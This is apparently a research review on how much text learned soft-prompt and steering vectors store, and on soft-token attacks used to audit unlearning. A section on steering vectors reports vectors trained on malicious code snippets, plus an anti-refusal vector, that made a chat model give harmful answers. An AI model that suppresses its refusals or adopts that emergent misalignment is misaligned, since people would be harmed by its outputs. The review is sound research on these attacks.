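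In *Context Cascade Compression*, Liu and Qiu (2025) trained both an encoder and a decoder. They report that 32 vectors were enough to reproduce a "disordered" English passage of 209 tokens exactly. They also show a Chinese example of 185 tokens, but give no scores for a larger set. This was light compression for the system, which could compress ordinary pages three times as heavily with 99.7% precision. The English passage also appears to be ordinary prose with its words in reverse order (it includes "completed was presentation the when smile a with walked"). Like the shifted tokens, it follows a simple rule, and it keeps the original words and their neighbours, so it is a much easier target than random text.

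## Random strings as a check on audits of unlearning

Anyone checking what a model still contains needs to know whether a vector stores a text or only helps the model produce it. A company may have to remove something from a trained model, such as a person's private details, a copyrighted book or instructions for making a weapon. The surest way is to retrain the model without that material, but for a large model this can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026). Machine unlearning methods are cheaper because they alter the existing model so that it no longer holds the unwanted content.

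It is hard to know whether unlearning has worked. A model that no longer answers a question may have lost the answer, or may only have learned not to give it when asked in the expected way. Auditors therefore try stronger ways to extract the answer, such as a learned prompt. The auditor adds a few vectors to a question and trains them until the unlearned model produces the removed text. If this succeeds, the auditor concludes that the model still contained the text.

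That conclusion is only safe if the vectors did not bring the text with them.

### Models that never saw the answers

Chen, Szyller and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, ran this audit on models that could not have contained the answers. Their main benchmark was TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Because the authors are fictitious, a model contains no information about them until researchers train it on TOFU. They then try to make the model forget some of the authors.

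The group applied seven unlearning methods to each of two Meta chat models, Llama 2 with seven billion weights and Llama 3 with eight billion, to try to remove a tenth of TOFU. For every answer, they counted how many learned vectors they had to add to the question before the model produced the answer, doubling the number after each failed search, up to 16. If unlearning had worked, the unlearned models should have needed more vectors than the models that still knew the answers.

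| Version of the model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained on TOFU, then unlearned (range over seven methods) | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

They all needed about three, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The standard deviations were above 3, so the test could have missed a small difference, but one would be of little use to an auditor.

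The first two rows are the most damaging to the audit. Llama 3 was, if anything, slightly harder to prompt when it had just trained on the answers than when it had never seen them, though it should have been much easier. So the number of vectors does not measure what the model knows, even before any unlearning. It depends more on how long the search runs. When Chen and colleagues allowed about three times as many steps, one or two vectors were enough for every answer.

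(Llama 2 is the cleaner of the two controls. Llama 3 came out after TOFU, and Chen and colleagues note that nobody can guarantee that such a model's training data excluded it.)

The other benchmark, *Who Is Harry Potter?*, is weaker evidence. In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 to forget the world of the Harry Potter books. Chen and colleagues needed an average of 4.1 to 6.5 vectors to extract the removed content from it, depending on how they formatted the question, and 5.6 for Llama 3. But Llama 3 was surely trained on a lot of text about Harry Potter, so the comparison lacks a model that never saw the content. The unlearned model had not forgotten much either. In a chat format, it revealed everything when the researchers rephrased their questions by hand. Auditors using learned prompts would have correctly concluded that the model retained the content,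 but apparently they would have concluded the same about any model.

### Four hundred random characters

The untrained model might have produced the TOFU answers because they are fluent English and fairly easy to guess, so the vectors only had to nudge it. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues trained vectors, with no question in front, to make the model produce random strings. They drew the characters uniformly from the 94 printable ones on a standard keyboard, excluding the space.

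One vector was enough for strings of 150 characters, and ten were enough for strings of over 400. At each reported length, the researchers found a working prompt for all five strings they tried, although some searches needed several restarts. Their introduction once gives the lengths in tokens, but the experiment measured them in characters.

There are 94¹⁵⁰, or about 10²⁹⁶, strings of 150 such characters, so the chance that a particular one was in the training data is practically zero. The model cannot predict the next character from the previous ones either. Each character takes log₂ 94, or about 6.55 bits, to specify, which gives

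150 × 6.55 ≈ 980 bits for one vector.

As with the random tokens in the ReFT test, all of this information must have come from the vector. If a TOFU answer has 40 tokens at 4 bits each, the figure used earlier for ordinary prose, it requires 160 bits. Even if the invented names double that to 320 bits, one vector can carry three times as much.

These lengths are also far below the limit. Ten vectors carried about 2,600 bits in this test, while Kuratov and colleagues stored more than 4,500 bits in a single vector with a similar model. Chen and colleagues stopped at ten vectors and 400 characters because they had limited computing power.

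The auditor claims that a model must contain whatever a learned prompt can make it produce. A random control settles the question because one counterexample is enough to refute such a strong claim. Refuting it does not show that unlearning worked, and Chen and colleagues point out that most of the seven methods are known to fail when someone just paraphrases the question. But this audit would also reject a perfect method.

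They also looked for a trace of the model's knowledge in the vectors themselves. A classifier learned to separate the vectors of untrained models from those of TOFU-trained models, but its results on vectors from unlearned models were inconclusive.

The published version is milder than the first draft. Its abstract describes learned prompts as a tool that "can be" inadequate "in a strong auditor setting" and recommends using them carefully. A strong auditor here has full access to the model and already knows the exact text to look for. This qualification matters because an auditor can use learned prompts without training them on that text.

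### Keeping the answer out of the training

The original audit, in *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024), trained vectors on the unlearned Harry Potter model to elicit only a cooperative opening to the reply. On TOFU, this opening was always "Sure, the answer is". The model then had to continue by itself. Because the training target did not include the answer, gradient descent could not encode it in the vectors, whatever their capacity, so the random-string objection does not apply to this design.

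The original Llama 2 answered 34.5% of 55 Harry Potter questions correctly, and the unlearned model answered 3.6%. The best learned prompt, a single vector shared by all the questions, raised the unlearned model's score to 30.9%. Separate vectors for each question did worse, at 25.5%, and so did a shared prompt of twenty vectors. If the vectors had been storing answers, using more of them should have raised the score.

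Schwinn and colleagues also trained a shared prompt on a quarter of the questions and tested it on the rest, where it scored 28.6%. This is close to its score on the training questions, which is good evidence that the prompt had not simply memorised them.

But the scoring makes the recovery look more impressive than it is. A question counted as answered if the right answer appeared in any of many attempts, including text decoded from the model's intermediate layers, whereas the 3.6% and 34.5% come from single attempts. Sampling 100 answers per question without any learned vector gave 27.8%, so most of the gain may come from repeated attempts. Some of it may also come from lucky guesses, but we can't tell how much because nobody gave the same number of attempts to a model that had never seen the books.

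Testing on new questions is not always enough, either. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model that predates TOFU, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about the invented authors. Its accuracy rose significantly on questions it had not trained on. As the model had never seen the answers, it must have picked up patterns that the questions share. There were ten questions per author, so some authors may also have appeared on both sides of the split. An auditor who saw the same rise in an unlearned model would probably have taken it for a recovered memory.

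### A limit on what the prompt can carry

Feng and colleagues propose that auditors declare an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the test may add. In the simplest case, the prompt consists of ordinary tokens, and ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry at most 150 bits. Suppose such a prompt makes an unlearned model produce a passage that would take 400 bits to encode using a model without the content. Barring a remarkable coincidence, about 250 of those bits must have come from information the unlearned model retained.

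As a yardstick they recommend the adversarial compression ratio, which divides the length of a text y by the length of the shortest prompt x that makes the model M produce it:

$$\mathrm{ACR}(M,y)=\frac{|y|}{\min\{|x| : M(x)=y\}}$$

If a prompt much shorter than a text can make a model output that text, the text is probably still stored in the model, but failing to find such a prompt is little evidence that it has been removed.

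The ratio counts tokens, which would be misleading for learned prompts. One vector takes up one position in the input, so a vector that stores a random string would appear to compress it more than a hundredfold. Counting bits avoids this, but even one vector, at nearly 1,000 bits, exceeds the limit for a short answer. An auditor would have to restrict the vector severely, use much longer targets, or go back to ordinary tokens. Chen and colleagues think that prompts of ordinary tokens might suit audits better because they are weaker, but searching for them takes a lot of computation, and it is unclear whether they could make a model produce a specific passage.

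A budget can also make an audit look worse than it is. Feng and colleagues examined an earlier attack on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology with just under 1,300 questions. The attack placed the same 100 tokens in front of every question and brought an unlearned model to nearly 55% accuracy. With four options, each answer takes 2 bits, so the correct answers amount to

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits,

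and 100 tokens can carry about 1,500. The prompt therefore had room for all of them. (It would need less than that, as guessing gets a quarter of the answers right.)

But the search for those 100 tokens had used fewer than ten questions, whose answers total less than 20 bits. It seems unlikely that the search put the answers to the other questions into the prompt.

To show that injection happens, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on the test answers, used that model and seven questions to find a prompt, and gave the prompt to the original Llama. Accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as support for injection, but the prompt could also have helped the original model use knowledge it already had, or choose letters more sensibly. A second prompt, found without the fine-tuned model, would have helped separate these explanations. The attack they examined raised accuracy mainly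 when the model had to choose a letter, with little improvement when it had to write out the answer.

Training one prompt to serve a whole task is another way to stop it from storing individual answers. In *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, Nordby (2025) trained shared prompts on large datasets, scored most of them on unseen data, and measured how accessible a behaviour is by the number of vectors a model needs to produce it. On chess games, a small Pythia model kept improving as the prompt grew to 1,024 vectors but still struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby takes this to suggest that the model had little hidden skill at chess. Here too, the count depends on how well the prompts are trained, and Nordby lacked the resources to train most of them until they stopped improving.

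### A reference model without the content

The most direct safeguard is to test the same learned prompts on a second model that never saw the content. This check exposed the problem on TOFU.

One of Nordby's experiments shows why the reference model needs learned prompts too. Nordby tried to undo the chat training of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, and measured how well the model predicted ordinary web text. A prompt of 64 learned vectors reduced the chat version's loss from 2.334 to 2.294, and one of the same length reduced the original model's loss from 2.310 to 2.285. Part of the chat version's improvement therefore had nothing to do with recovering lost behaviour, and a small gap remained between the two models. If only the chat version had been given a prompt, its chat training would have seemed completely undone, because 2.294 is lower than 2.310.

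The ideal reference for unlearning is a model retrained from scratch without the removed content. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls this the gold standard but considers it infeasible for modern language models. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) closely approximated such a reference for each of nine small models. They trained each model further on two sets of invented facts, one to forget and one to keep, and made the reference by repeating the training without the facts to forget.

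Even this reference is not exact, because training has some randomness. When Yang and Yeung rebuilt it, the surprisal of nine facts in ten typically changed by at most 1.3 bits, but in the noisiest family of models that limit was 4.2 bits. If an unlearned model differs from its reference by less than this variation, an auditor cannot distinguish the difference from training randomness.

They also developed a screen that works without the reference. It checks whether the model predicts reworded versions of the supposedly forgotten facts more easily than similar invented facts it never learned. Across 45 combinations of model and random seed, the screen rejected the model that knew the facts every time and accepted the reference 44 times.

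The screen rejected every candidate on TOFU. A model trained only on the 90% of TOFU that it was supposed to keep could already predict the answers in the other 10% much more easily than answers to new questions, because the style of the invented biographies reveals a lot about the answers. The proper reference for TOFU is therefore a model trained on the rest of the dataset. Chen and colleagues used models trained on none of it, which makes their result stronger, since those models had less relevant information and still needed no more vectors.

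Yang and Yeung's work also gives auditors a reason to keep using learned prompts. In one test, they left a model's knowledge intact and only lowered the scores of the answer tokens at the output. The altered model passed every check based only on its predictions in 12 of the 45 cases. They conclude that detecting this kind of suppression requires either retraining the model on the content to see how fast it returns, or access to the model's internals. Learned prompts use such access, but Yang and Yeung did not train any on the reference or unlearned models.

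*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) estimates how much knowledge remains in the model's representations. Models with more residual knowledge were more vulnerable to later attacks that fine-tuned them on a few harmless examples or removed a direction associated with refusal. The estimate doesn't depend on getting the model to recite the text, so an auditor who uses it doesn't have to ask whether a prompt supplied the words.

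## Exact reproduction compared with usefulness: benchmark and transfer tests

Most of the experiments so far tested only whether the model reproduced its target. Tarasov and colleagues also tested what else their vectors did to the model. Vectors that made Llama 3.1 8B recite a short text perfectly also made it much worse at judging how that text should continue, even when the text was in its context.

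### One token at a time

Their method, progressive cramming, described earlier, adds one token of the target at a time. After each addition, training continues from the vector found so far, with up to 1,000 steps for the new token and 10,000 for the whole passage. The result is the longest opening of the passage that the model predicts without error. Full cramming, the older procedure from Kuratov and colleagues, fixes the length in advance and requires only 99% accuracy.

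The size of the additions made little difference. With SmolLM2 1.7B, a small open model, adding 128 tokens at a time recovered 335 tokens on average, compared with 334 when adding one at a time. Doubling the length after each success, and then searching for the exact limit, recovered only 241 to 273. The search method can therefore make the same model seem to have about a quarter less capacity.

### What the last one per cent costs

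The collapse from 99.1% accuracy under teacher forcing to 0.4% under greedy decoding, described at the start, comes from a run of full cramming on 50 passages. Tarasov and colleagues report two other runs of full cramming on the same model, also with passages of 1,568 tokens, and their greedy scores are quite different:

| Run on Llama 3.1 8B | Teacher-forced accuracy | Wrong tokens per passage | Greedy recovery |
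|---|---|---|---|
| The run cited here | 99.07% | 14.6 | 0.4% |
| Second run | 99.72% | 4.4 | 1.3% |
| Third run | 99.96% | 0.6 | 40.4% |

The third column, which is calculated from the accuracy and the length, explains most of the disagreement. With an average of 0.6 errors per passage, many passages have none, and greedy decoding can reproduce those in full. The scores in the third run fit this explanation. Their standard deviation is 48.6 points, almost exactly what it would be if 40% of the passages were reproduced in full and the rest hardly at all.

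In the run cited here, the model got the first and second tokens wrong in every passage, and the third in 60% of them. These positions are probably hard because the model has few or no preceding words to use, so it must rely almost entirely on the vector. They also make up a tiny part of a loss that covers 1,568 tokens. Tripling the weight of the first two tokens reduced errors on the first from 100% of passages to 28%, but the second was still wrong in 96%. Greedy recovery rose only to 1.5%.

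In exact arithmetic, perfect accuracy under teacher forcing would guarantee perfect greedy decoding. Tarasov and colleagues accordingly list 100% for progressive cramming in their main results, but they report in an appendix that greedy decoding recovered only about 68 to 70% from vectors produced this way for Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 1.4B.

The cause is rounding. During training, the software processes the whole passage at once, whereas greedy decoding processes a text that grows one token at a time. The attention code adds numbers in an order that depends on the length of the text, which changes the last digits of the result. Progressive cramming stops as soon as the right token is ahead by any amount, so a tiny change can put another token first, and one such error near the beginning makes the rest of the output wrong.

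One remedy is to decode with a fixed length, as in training, which restored most of the lost tokens. The other is to train until each correct token is clearly more probable than any alternative. When training aimed to make it about 2.7 times as probable as the most probable incorrect token, and put extra weight on tokens that fell short, greedy recovery for Llama reached 100%, but the recovered length dropped from 1,438 tokens to 700. The amount of text one vector "holds" can therefore differ by a factor of two depending on how robust the recovery has to be.

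### Benchmarks with the vector in place

To test whether the vectors were useful, Tarasov and colleagues used HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most plausible of four endings to a short passage, and ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. They trained a separate vector for each item's text, placed it in front of the original text, and had the model score the four options. Guessing would get 25% of the items right.

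| Model | HellaSwag, text only | HellaSwag, vector and text | ARC-Easy, text only | ARC-Easy, vector and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.9% | 40.8% | 63.5% | 43.3% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 53.6% | 37.0% | 67.3% | 56.0% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 44.0% | 37.6% | 53.1% | 49.1% |

On HellaSwag, Llama's margin over guessing fell by more than half with a vector. The scores with a vector include only items whose text the model reproduced perfectly under teacher forcing, so failed recovery can't explain the drop. The vectors from full cramming caused a similar drop.

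This test places the vector before its text, as in training. Gradient descent made every token of the text probable but did not constrain what the model would predict after the last one. Side effects on those later predictions would not have raised the training loss, so it makes sense that the damage appears in the choice of an ending.

Another test, on SmolLM2, removed the text and kept only the vector. Accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 68.7% to 30.9%, although the model could still reproduce the question word for word from the vector. This is a harsh test, because the vector primes the model to predict the first word of the question, but the model has to score an answer at that point instead. The result shows the model can't use the stored question directly. It might do better if it could generate the question first.

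The biggest effect was on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Each prompt contained five solved examples and a new question, and the model had to write its answer. Llama's accuracy was 63.2% with the plain prompt, zero when a vector replaced the whole prompt, and 62.7% with a random vector as a control.

Tarasov and colleagues take this as confirmation that the learned vector disrupts the model and that an unfamiliar input alone does not. But the two conditions also differ in whether the model had the question as ordinary text. A random vector contains nothing about the question, so Llama could only have scored 62.7% if that text was still there. With the learned vector alone, the model begins writing at the point where training had it produce the prompt. It may simply have recited the prompt, which would explain why none of its outputs contained a valid answer.

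A fairer comparison uses the vectors that stored only the five examples, with the question left as text:

| Model | Plain prompt | Random vector | Vector for the five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% | 62.7% | 48.1% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 51.0% | 46.7% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.1% | 59.2% | 56.1% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 28.2% | 27.0% | 21.3% |

The learned vector clearly did harm to Llama that the random one did not, so the claim that the harm comes specifically from the learned vector is well supported for that model. It is not well supported for SmolLM2, because the scores with the two vectors were within a point of each other, and with 512 questions, chance alone can move each score by about two points.

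Some evidence also suggests that a model can use the stored text after reproducing it. The researchers stored 32-token openings of 16 books in vectors for SmolLM2 and let the model write 64 tokens, so that it first reproduced the opening and then continued it. A language model acting as judge rated 15 of the 16 openings adequately restored, ten of the continuations relevant and eight coherent. Adding a term to the loss that kept the model's hidden states close to their usual values raised the number of relevant continuations to twelve and coherent ones to ten. Each gain is only two passages, but this suggests that some of the damage comes from the training objective and is avoidable.

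### Where in the network the vector acts

Every layer can attend to the vector, which receives 20 to 60% of all attention in some layers. To test whether those layers cause the damage, Tarasov and colleagues blocked attention to the vector in chosen layers of Llama and measured both recitation and HellaSwag accuracy.

Blocking one of the earliest layers sharply reduced recitation. The layers that attended most to the vector are late in the network, and blocking any one of them barely changed either score.

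The researchers then blocked more and more layers at once. When they started from the first layer, HellaSwag accuracy was back to normal once the first several layers were blocked, while recitation got steadily worse. When they started from the last layer, accuracy stayed low until they reached the early layers. Pythia and SmolLM2 behaved the same way.

The vector therefore has its effect mainly in the early layers. Later positions presumably pick up its information there and carry it forward in their own hidden states, which would make attention to the vector in later layers mostly redundant. The amount of attention a vector receives is thus a poor guide to how much the model depends on it. The experiment also could not separate the recitation from the damage by layer, because the early layers were responsible for both.

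### Depth, width and a network with random layers

When the group cut Llama 3.1 8B down to its first few layers, the recovered length fell steeply, as described earlier. They repeated this with other models, again with a short period of retraining on web text after the cut. The table gives the average number of tokens recovered perfectly:

| Model | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | All layers |
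|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 50 | 241 | 404 | 455 | 335 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 20 | 39 | 114 | 300 | not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | 79 | 147 | 192 | 421 | 512 |
| Qwen3 8B | 119 | 180 | 304 | 625 | 774 |

Tarasov and colleagues' conclusion that capacity rises steadily with both depth and model size holds for the two Qwen models but not for SmolLM2. With two layers, SmolLM2 beat every larger model, including the two with eight billion weights, and its full 24-layer network recovered less than its four-layer version.

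The second exception is probably another effect of the optimiser. The full SmolLM2 recovered 335 tokens at the table's learning rate of 0.1, but 455 at 0.5 and 500 at 1.0. The table might look more regular if it used the best rate for each model.

To test the effect of width, the group took three SmolLM2 models of different sizes and kept eight layers of each. With vectors of 576, 960 and 2,048 numbers, they recovered 42, 85 and 429 tokens. Between the second and third models, the vector roughly doubles in size and the recovered length grows fivefold. Better prediction can't account for all of that increase, because the bits gained also rose more than fourfold, from 465 to 2,029.

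Another experiment in the appendix bears more directly on what the language model contributes. The researchers replaced one part of SmolLM2 with random weights, left the other parts as they were, and repeated the recovery test on books without any retraining:

| Part with random weights | Tokens recovered | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 335 | 1,208 |
| Input embeddings | 174 | 2,532 |
| All transformer layers | 148 | 4,396 |
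| Output matrix | 34 | 503 |

This is close to the control that the *Alice* experiment lacked. A network with random layers has learned neither grammar nor the text of any book, yet one vector made it reproduce 148 tokens of ordinary prose, so nearly all of that text must have come from the vector.

The random network's gain of 4,396 bits over 148 tokens is about 30 bits per token, while a uniform guess over Llama's vocabulary would need only 17. Without the vector, the network puts high probability on the wrong tokens, and much of the gain comes from correcting this. But even at 10 bits per token, roughly the number needed if one knows only how common each token is, 148 tokens would need about 1,500 bits, which is more than the vector gave the trained model.

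Trained layers are therefore not necessary for reading a substantial amount of text out of a vector. In the intact model, 1,208 bits were enough for 335 tokens because the model could predict so much of the rest. This supports the view of Kuratov and colleagues that storage does not depend on knowledge of language, and it also shows what that knowledge adds. (The trained input embeddings and output matrix were still in place, so the network was not entirely untrained. The test also used only one learning rate.)

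### More context, almost the same capacity

If the model's predictions help a vector reproduce longer text, then giving the model more context should increase the recovered length. Tarasov and colleagues tested this with SmolLM2. They gave the model between 128 and 1,024 tokens of a book as ordinary text and used the vector to recover only what came next.

| Visible tokens | Tokens recovered | Bits gained | Bits per recovered token |
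|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 335 | 1,208 | 3.6 |
| 128 | 362 | 1,255 | 3.5 |
| 256 | 353 | 1,205 | 3.4 |
| 512 | 364 | 1,206 | 3.3 |
| 1,024 | 360 | 1,154 | 3.2 |

The recovered length barely changed. The researchers conclude that capacity depends on the text the vector encodes, not on how much surrounding text the model can see.

The last column, bits divided by tokens, suggests that the visible text did help predict the continuation, although this looks at first like evidence against it. As the visible text grew, the continuation required fewer bits per token, falling from about 3.6 to 3.2. With the total fixed at 1,208 bits, that drop would increase the recovered length from 335 to about 377 tokens. The observed 360 is close to this, given how much the passages varied.

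The saving is small because the model already has plenty of context. Even with no visible text, it predicts the 200th token of a passage from the 199 before it. A thousand more words from earlier in the book add names and subject matter, but help little with the grammar of the current sentence. Adding earlier text therefore tests only whether more context would improve prediction much further. Taking away predictive help requires removing or scrambling the preceding words, as the single-pass experiments and the shuffled controls do.

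### A projection that worked only on its own texts

The group also tried to describe the vectors more economically. Instead of training all 2,048 numbers of a SmolLM2 vector e directly, they trained 256 numbers z and computed e from them:

$$e=Wz+b$$

W is a matrix that turns the 256 numbers into 2,048, and b is a constant offset. When gradient descent fitted W, b and z separately for each passage, the average recovery rose from 335 tokens to 957. The improvement reflects a better search rather than a smaller vector, because W could change and e could still take any value.

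The researchers then trained one W and b for 50 passages together, with a separate z for each, and recovered 742 tokens per passage, a gain of 2,566 bits. This shared set of 256 directions transferred poorly to new passages. When the researchers froze W and b and trained only z for 50 new passages, they recovered an average of 8.7 tokens, a gain of 36 bits.

The failure is less surprising given how much each z would have had to store. The 50 passages gained 128,000 bits in total, so if each passage's text were stored in its own z, each of z's 256 numbers would carry 10 bits. An ordinary SmolLM2 vector carries about 0.6 bits per number. W and b, which all the passages share, contain more than 526,000 learned numbers, more than enough to hold the 128,000 bits. Much of the text was probably stored there, with z doing little more than selecting a passage.

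The researchers found this by testing the same learned numbers on texts not used to train them. Testing recovery on the original passages could not have revealed it.

The result also counts against another of their suggestions, that solutions are so common that even a random set of 256 directions would contain some. The frozen W was one such set, and it contained almost no solutions for new texts. In the GPT-2 study by Subramani and colleagues, shortened vectors passed through an untrained random matrix still recovered many sentences, but those sentences were much shorter.

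### Scattered vectors and tight clusters

If a vector's position carries information about its text, then several vectors for the same text should end up close together. Steering vectors for the same text clustered in GPT-2, but input vectors were scattered.

Tarasov and colleagues started from the same vector each time and trained it on the same passage with different learning rates. The solutions worked equally well, with information gains within 2% of each other, but they lay in nearly unrelated directions. Measured from the common starting point, the cosine similarity between solutions was 0.18 for Llama, 0.24 for Pythia and 0.04 for Gemma, where 1 would mean the same direction and unrelated directions would give about 0.02. (The large distances between solutions, mentioned earlier, add little to this. Two perpendicular steps of equal length always end 1.41 times that length apart, and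 the measured values were 1.5 to 1.6.)

Part of the scatter may come from the learning rates, since the highest rate moved the vectors 15 to 43 times as far as the lowest. But Kuratov and colleagues used one fixed rate, and their vectors were still scattered. They also decoded from points on the straight lines between 32 vectors for one 64-token text, and every line they examined had points that decoded with errors. In GPT-2, averaging the vectors had done almost no harm. The contrast therefore doesn't just come from the way the GPT-2 plot was drawn.

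Several differences between the experiments could explain it:

- **Place.** The GPT-2 vectors entered at layer 6, halfway through the network. Input vectors pass through every layer, which may give the model more ways to arrive at the same output.
- **Starting point and step size.** The GPT-2 vectors started from small random numbers, typically around 0.05, and the layer-6 runs used a learning rate of 1. The first step of the Adam optimiser changes each number by about the learning rate, so all eight searches would have left their starting points behind at once. Kuratov's group used a rate of 0.01, which lets a vector stay nearer to where it began.
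- **Spare room.** A text of 64 tokens needs perhaps 250 bits, about a seventh of what the model in the scattered case could take from one vector. GPT-2 had less to spare, since cutting its vector from 768 numbers to 576 already reduced recovery. The more room is left over, the more vectors will do.

Length alone is an unlikely explanation, because 64 tokens is well within the range of lengths of the GPT-2 sentences. Nobody has changed these factors one at a time. A simple first test would be to train vectors for the same sentences at the input and at layer 6 of one model, using the same optimiser.

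The only test with shuffled text in the progressive cramming study is also about geometry. The study compared versions of one passage that shared their first 64 tokens. After that point, one version had its words in random order, another was in lower case, and a third continued with text that Llama had written. The plotted paths of the vectors coincided as the target grew through the shared opening, then separated immediately afterwards.

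They take the different path for lower-case text as a sign that the method follows tokens rather than meaning. That may be right, but lower-case words are often different tokens, so the vector had a different target and would have had to move differently in any case. More importantly, they report only the paths for these versions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the vector stored less of the shuffled passage than of the original.

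### One line of harmful code and eight unrelated questions

Steering vectors can also do the opposite, recovering almost none of the target but changing behaviour broadly. Dunefsky (2025), in *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, trained each vector on a single example and tested it on questions unrelated to that example.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model to write insecure code and found that it then gave harmful answers to ordinary questions as well, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Dunefsky wanted to know whether one vector and one example could produce the same effect.

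The model was Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct. The training prompt asked for a web server in Python and included the beginning of a harmless program. Gradient descent then adjusted a steering vector to make a harmful continuation more probable. Dunefsky trained four such vectors, one each for code that deletes all files, sends out the file of user accounts, lets a visitor run any command, or opens a "reverse shell" through which an attacker can take control. Because the steered model often refused to answer, Dunefsky added another vector that suppresses refusals, and tested it alone as a control.

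The test consisted of the eight open-ended questions from the original study, with 150 to 200 sampled answers to each. Another language model rated the answers, and those from the harmful-code vectors were much more likely to be harmful than those from either control. Dunefsky also counted how many of the first 100 answers to a question contained certain words:

| Question and word | Delete files | Send accounts | Run commands | Reverse shell | Anti-refusal only | No vector |
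|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler of the world: "surveil" | 2 | 27 | 18 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Ruler of the world: "suppress" | 3 | 18 | 19 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Dinner party: "Hitler" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Quick money: "scam" | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Gender roles: "nurturing" | 2 | 33 | 26 | 7 | 26 | 0 |

The first two rows are good evidence of transfer for at least three of the vectors, but the vector for deleting files had little effect on either row. The last two rows show no evidence of transfer. "Scam" was about as common without any vector, and the anti-refusal vector alone produced "nurturing" as often as most of the harmful-code vectors did. Without that control, the answers about gender roles would also have looked like evidence of transfer.

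Many answers were still harmless, and code that was less obviously malicious seemed to have no wider effect. Strengthening the vector helped only up to a point. With the reverse-shell vector, moderate strength produced answers about suppressing dissent, but at high strength the specific example displaced the general trait, and the answers turned into code and remarks about hacking.

A researcher on the original study suggested in a comment that the vectors didn't memorise their snippets because a steering vector has no way to memorise an example. The recovery experiments rule that out as a general explanation, because even the smallest GPT-2 can reproduce more than a hundred words from one vector. Dunefsky agreed that using a single vector makes memorising harder, but also pointed to the training objective, which seems the more likely reason.

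Training aimed for a set log probability for the harmful code instead of maximising it. The target was three quarters of the log probability that the unsteered model gives the same code when asked outright for something malicious. For one snippet, the unsteered probability was around 10⁻¹⁰, so the target was around 10⁻⁷·⁵, or about three in a hundred million. Greedy decoding would almost never produce the snippet from a vector trained to that target, so the vector would score close to zero on a recovery test.

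The four vectors had cosine similarities between 0.22 and 0.37, well above the level for unrelated directions. They were more alike than most of the equally good vectors that Tarasov and colleagues found for a single passage. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models, layers and objectives differ. But it fits the idea that the steering vectors share a component for something the model already represents, while a vector trained for exact recovery mostly encodes details of one text.

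Transfer tests can show that the model supplied an answer. Recovery can't, because when a model reproduces the text its vector was trained on, that text may have been stored in the vector. The reverse-shell vector wasn't trained on a question about dinner guests, so gradient descent had no answer to store, and the names in the model's replies must have come from the model. Leaving the answer out of training in the unlearning audits was informative for the same reason.

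The HellaSwag results don't show that a vector contains only stored text, because a vector could depend heavily on the model's predictions and still disturb other behaviour. Successful transfer also doesn't show how much of its training example a vector has stored. To test how exact storage and general influence are related, one could continue training one of the harmful-code vectors until the model reproduced the snippet exactly, testing it on the eight questions along the way. If the wider effect faded as reproduction improved, that would be direct evidence of a trade-off between the two within a single vector.

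## What a gap between natural, shuffled and random text can show

Nine of the studies described so far used scrambled or random text to find out what a vector was doing. Their authors came to rather different conclusions:

| Study | Model | Where the vector enters | Control text | Metric | Result | Authors' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subramani and colleagues, 2019 | LSTM | Hidden state, every step | Uniform random tokens | BLEU | News nearly perfect; random text drops quickly beyond 25 tokens | Memorisation cannot fully explain recovery |
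| Subramani and Suresh, 2020 | GPT-2 | Embeddings, all layers, output | Uniform random tokens | BLEU | Five times the error on real text | Vectors memorise and also use the model |
| Subramani and colleagues, 2022 | GPT-2 | Layer 6 | Shuffled tokens; uniform random tokens | BLEU | Books best, then shuffled, then random | Vectors do not simply memorise |
| Ge and colleagues, 2023 | LLaMA with a trained encoder | Input, 128 vectors | Shifted tokens; random tokens | BLEU | 99.3 for normal text, 3.5 and 0.2 for the controls | Models memorise much as people do |
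| Wu and colleagues, 2024 | LLaMA-1 7B and 13B | Last prompt token, one layer | Scrambled words; random tokens | Prefix match | 2,048 tokens of *Alice*, at most 128 random tokens | Recall of the book may have helped |
| Kuratov and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | Input | Random words | 99% accuracy; bits | 1,568 against 792 tokens; 4,866 against 4,541 bits | Capacity does not depend on language |
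| Mezentsev and Oseledets, 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | Input, two vectors, single pass | Random words | 99% accuracy | 724 against 512 tokens | The process does not fully use the model's language ability |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 2 and 3 chat models | Input | Random characters | Exact reproduction | 150 characters from one vector | Learned prompts cannot reliably audit unlearning |
| Liang and colleagues, 2026 | DeepSeek-OCR | Input, from an image | Random letters | Precision | 88.0% against 19.8% in Tiny mode | Accuracy comes from language, not vision |

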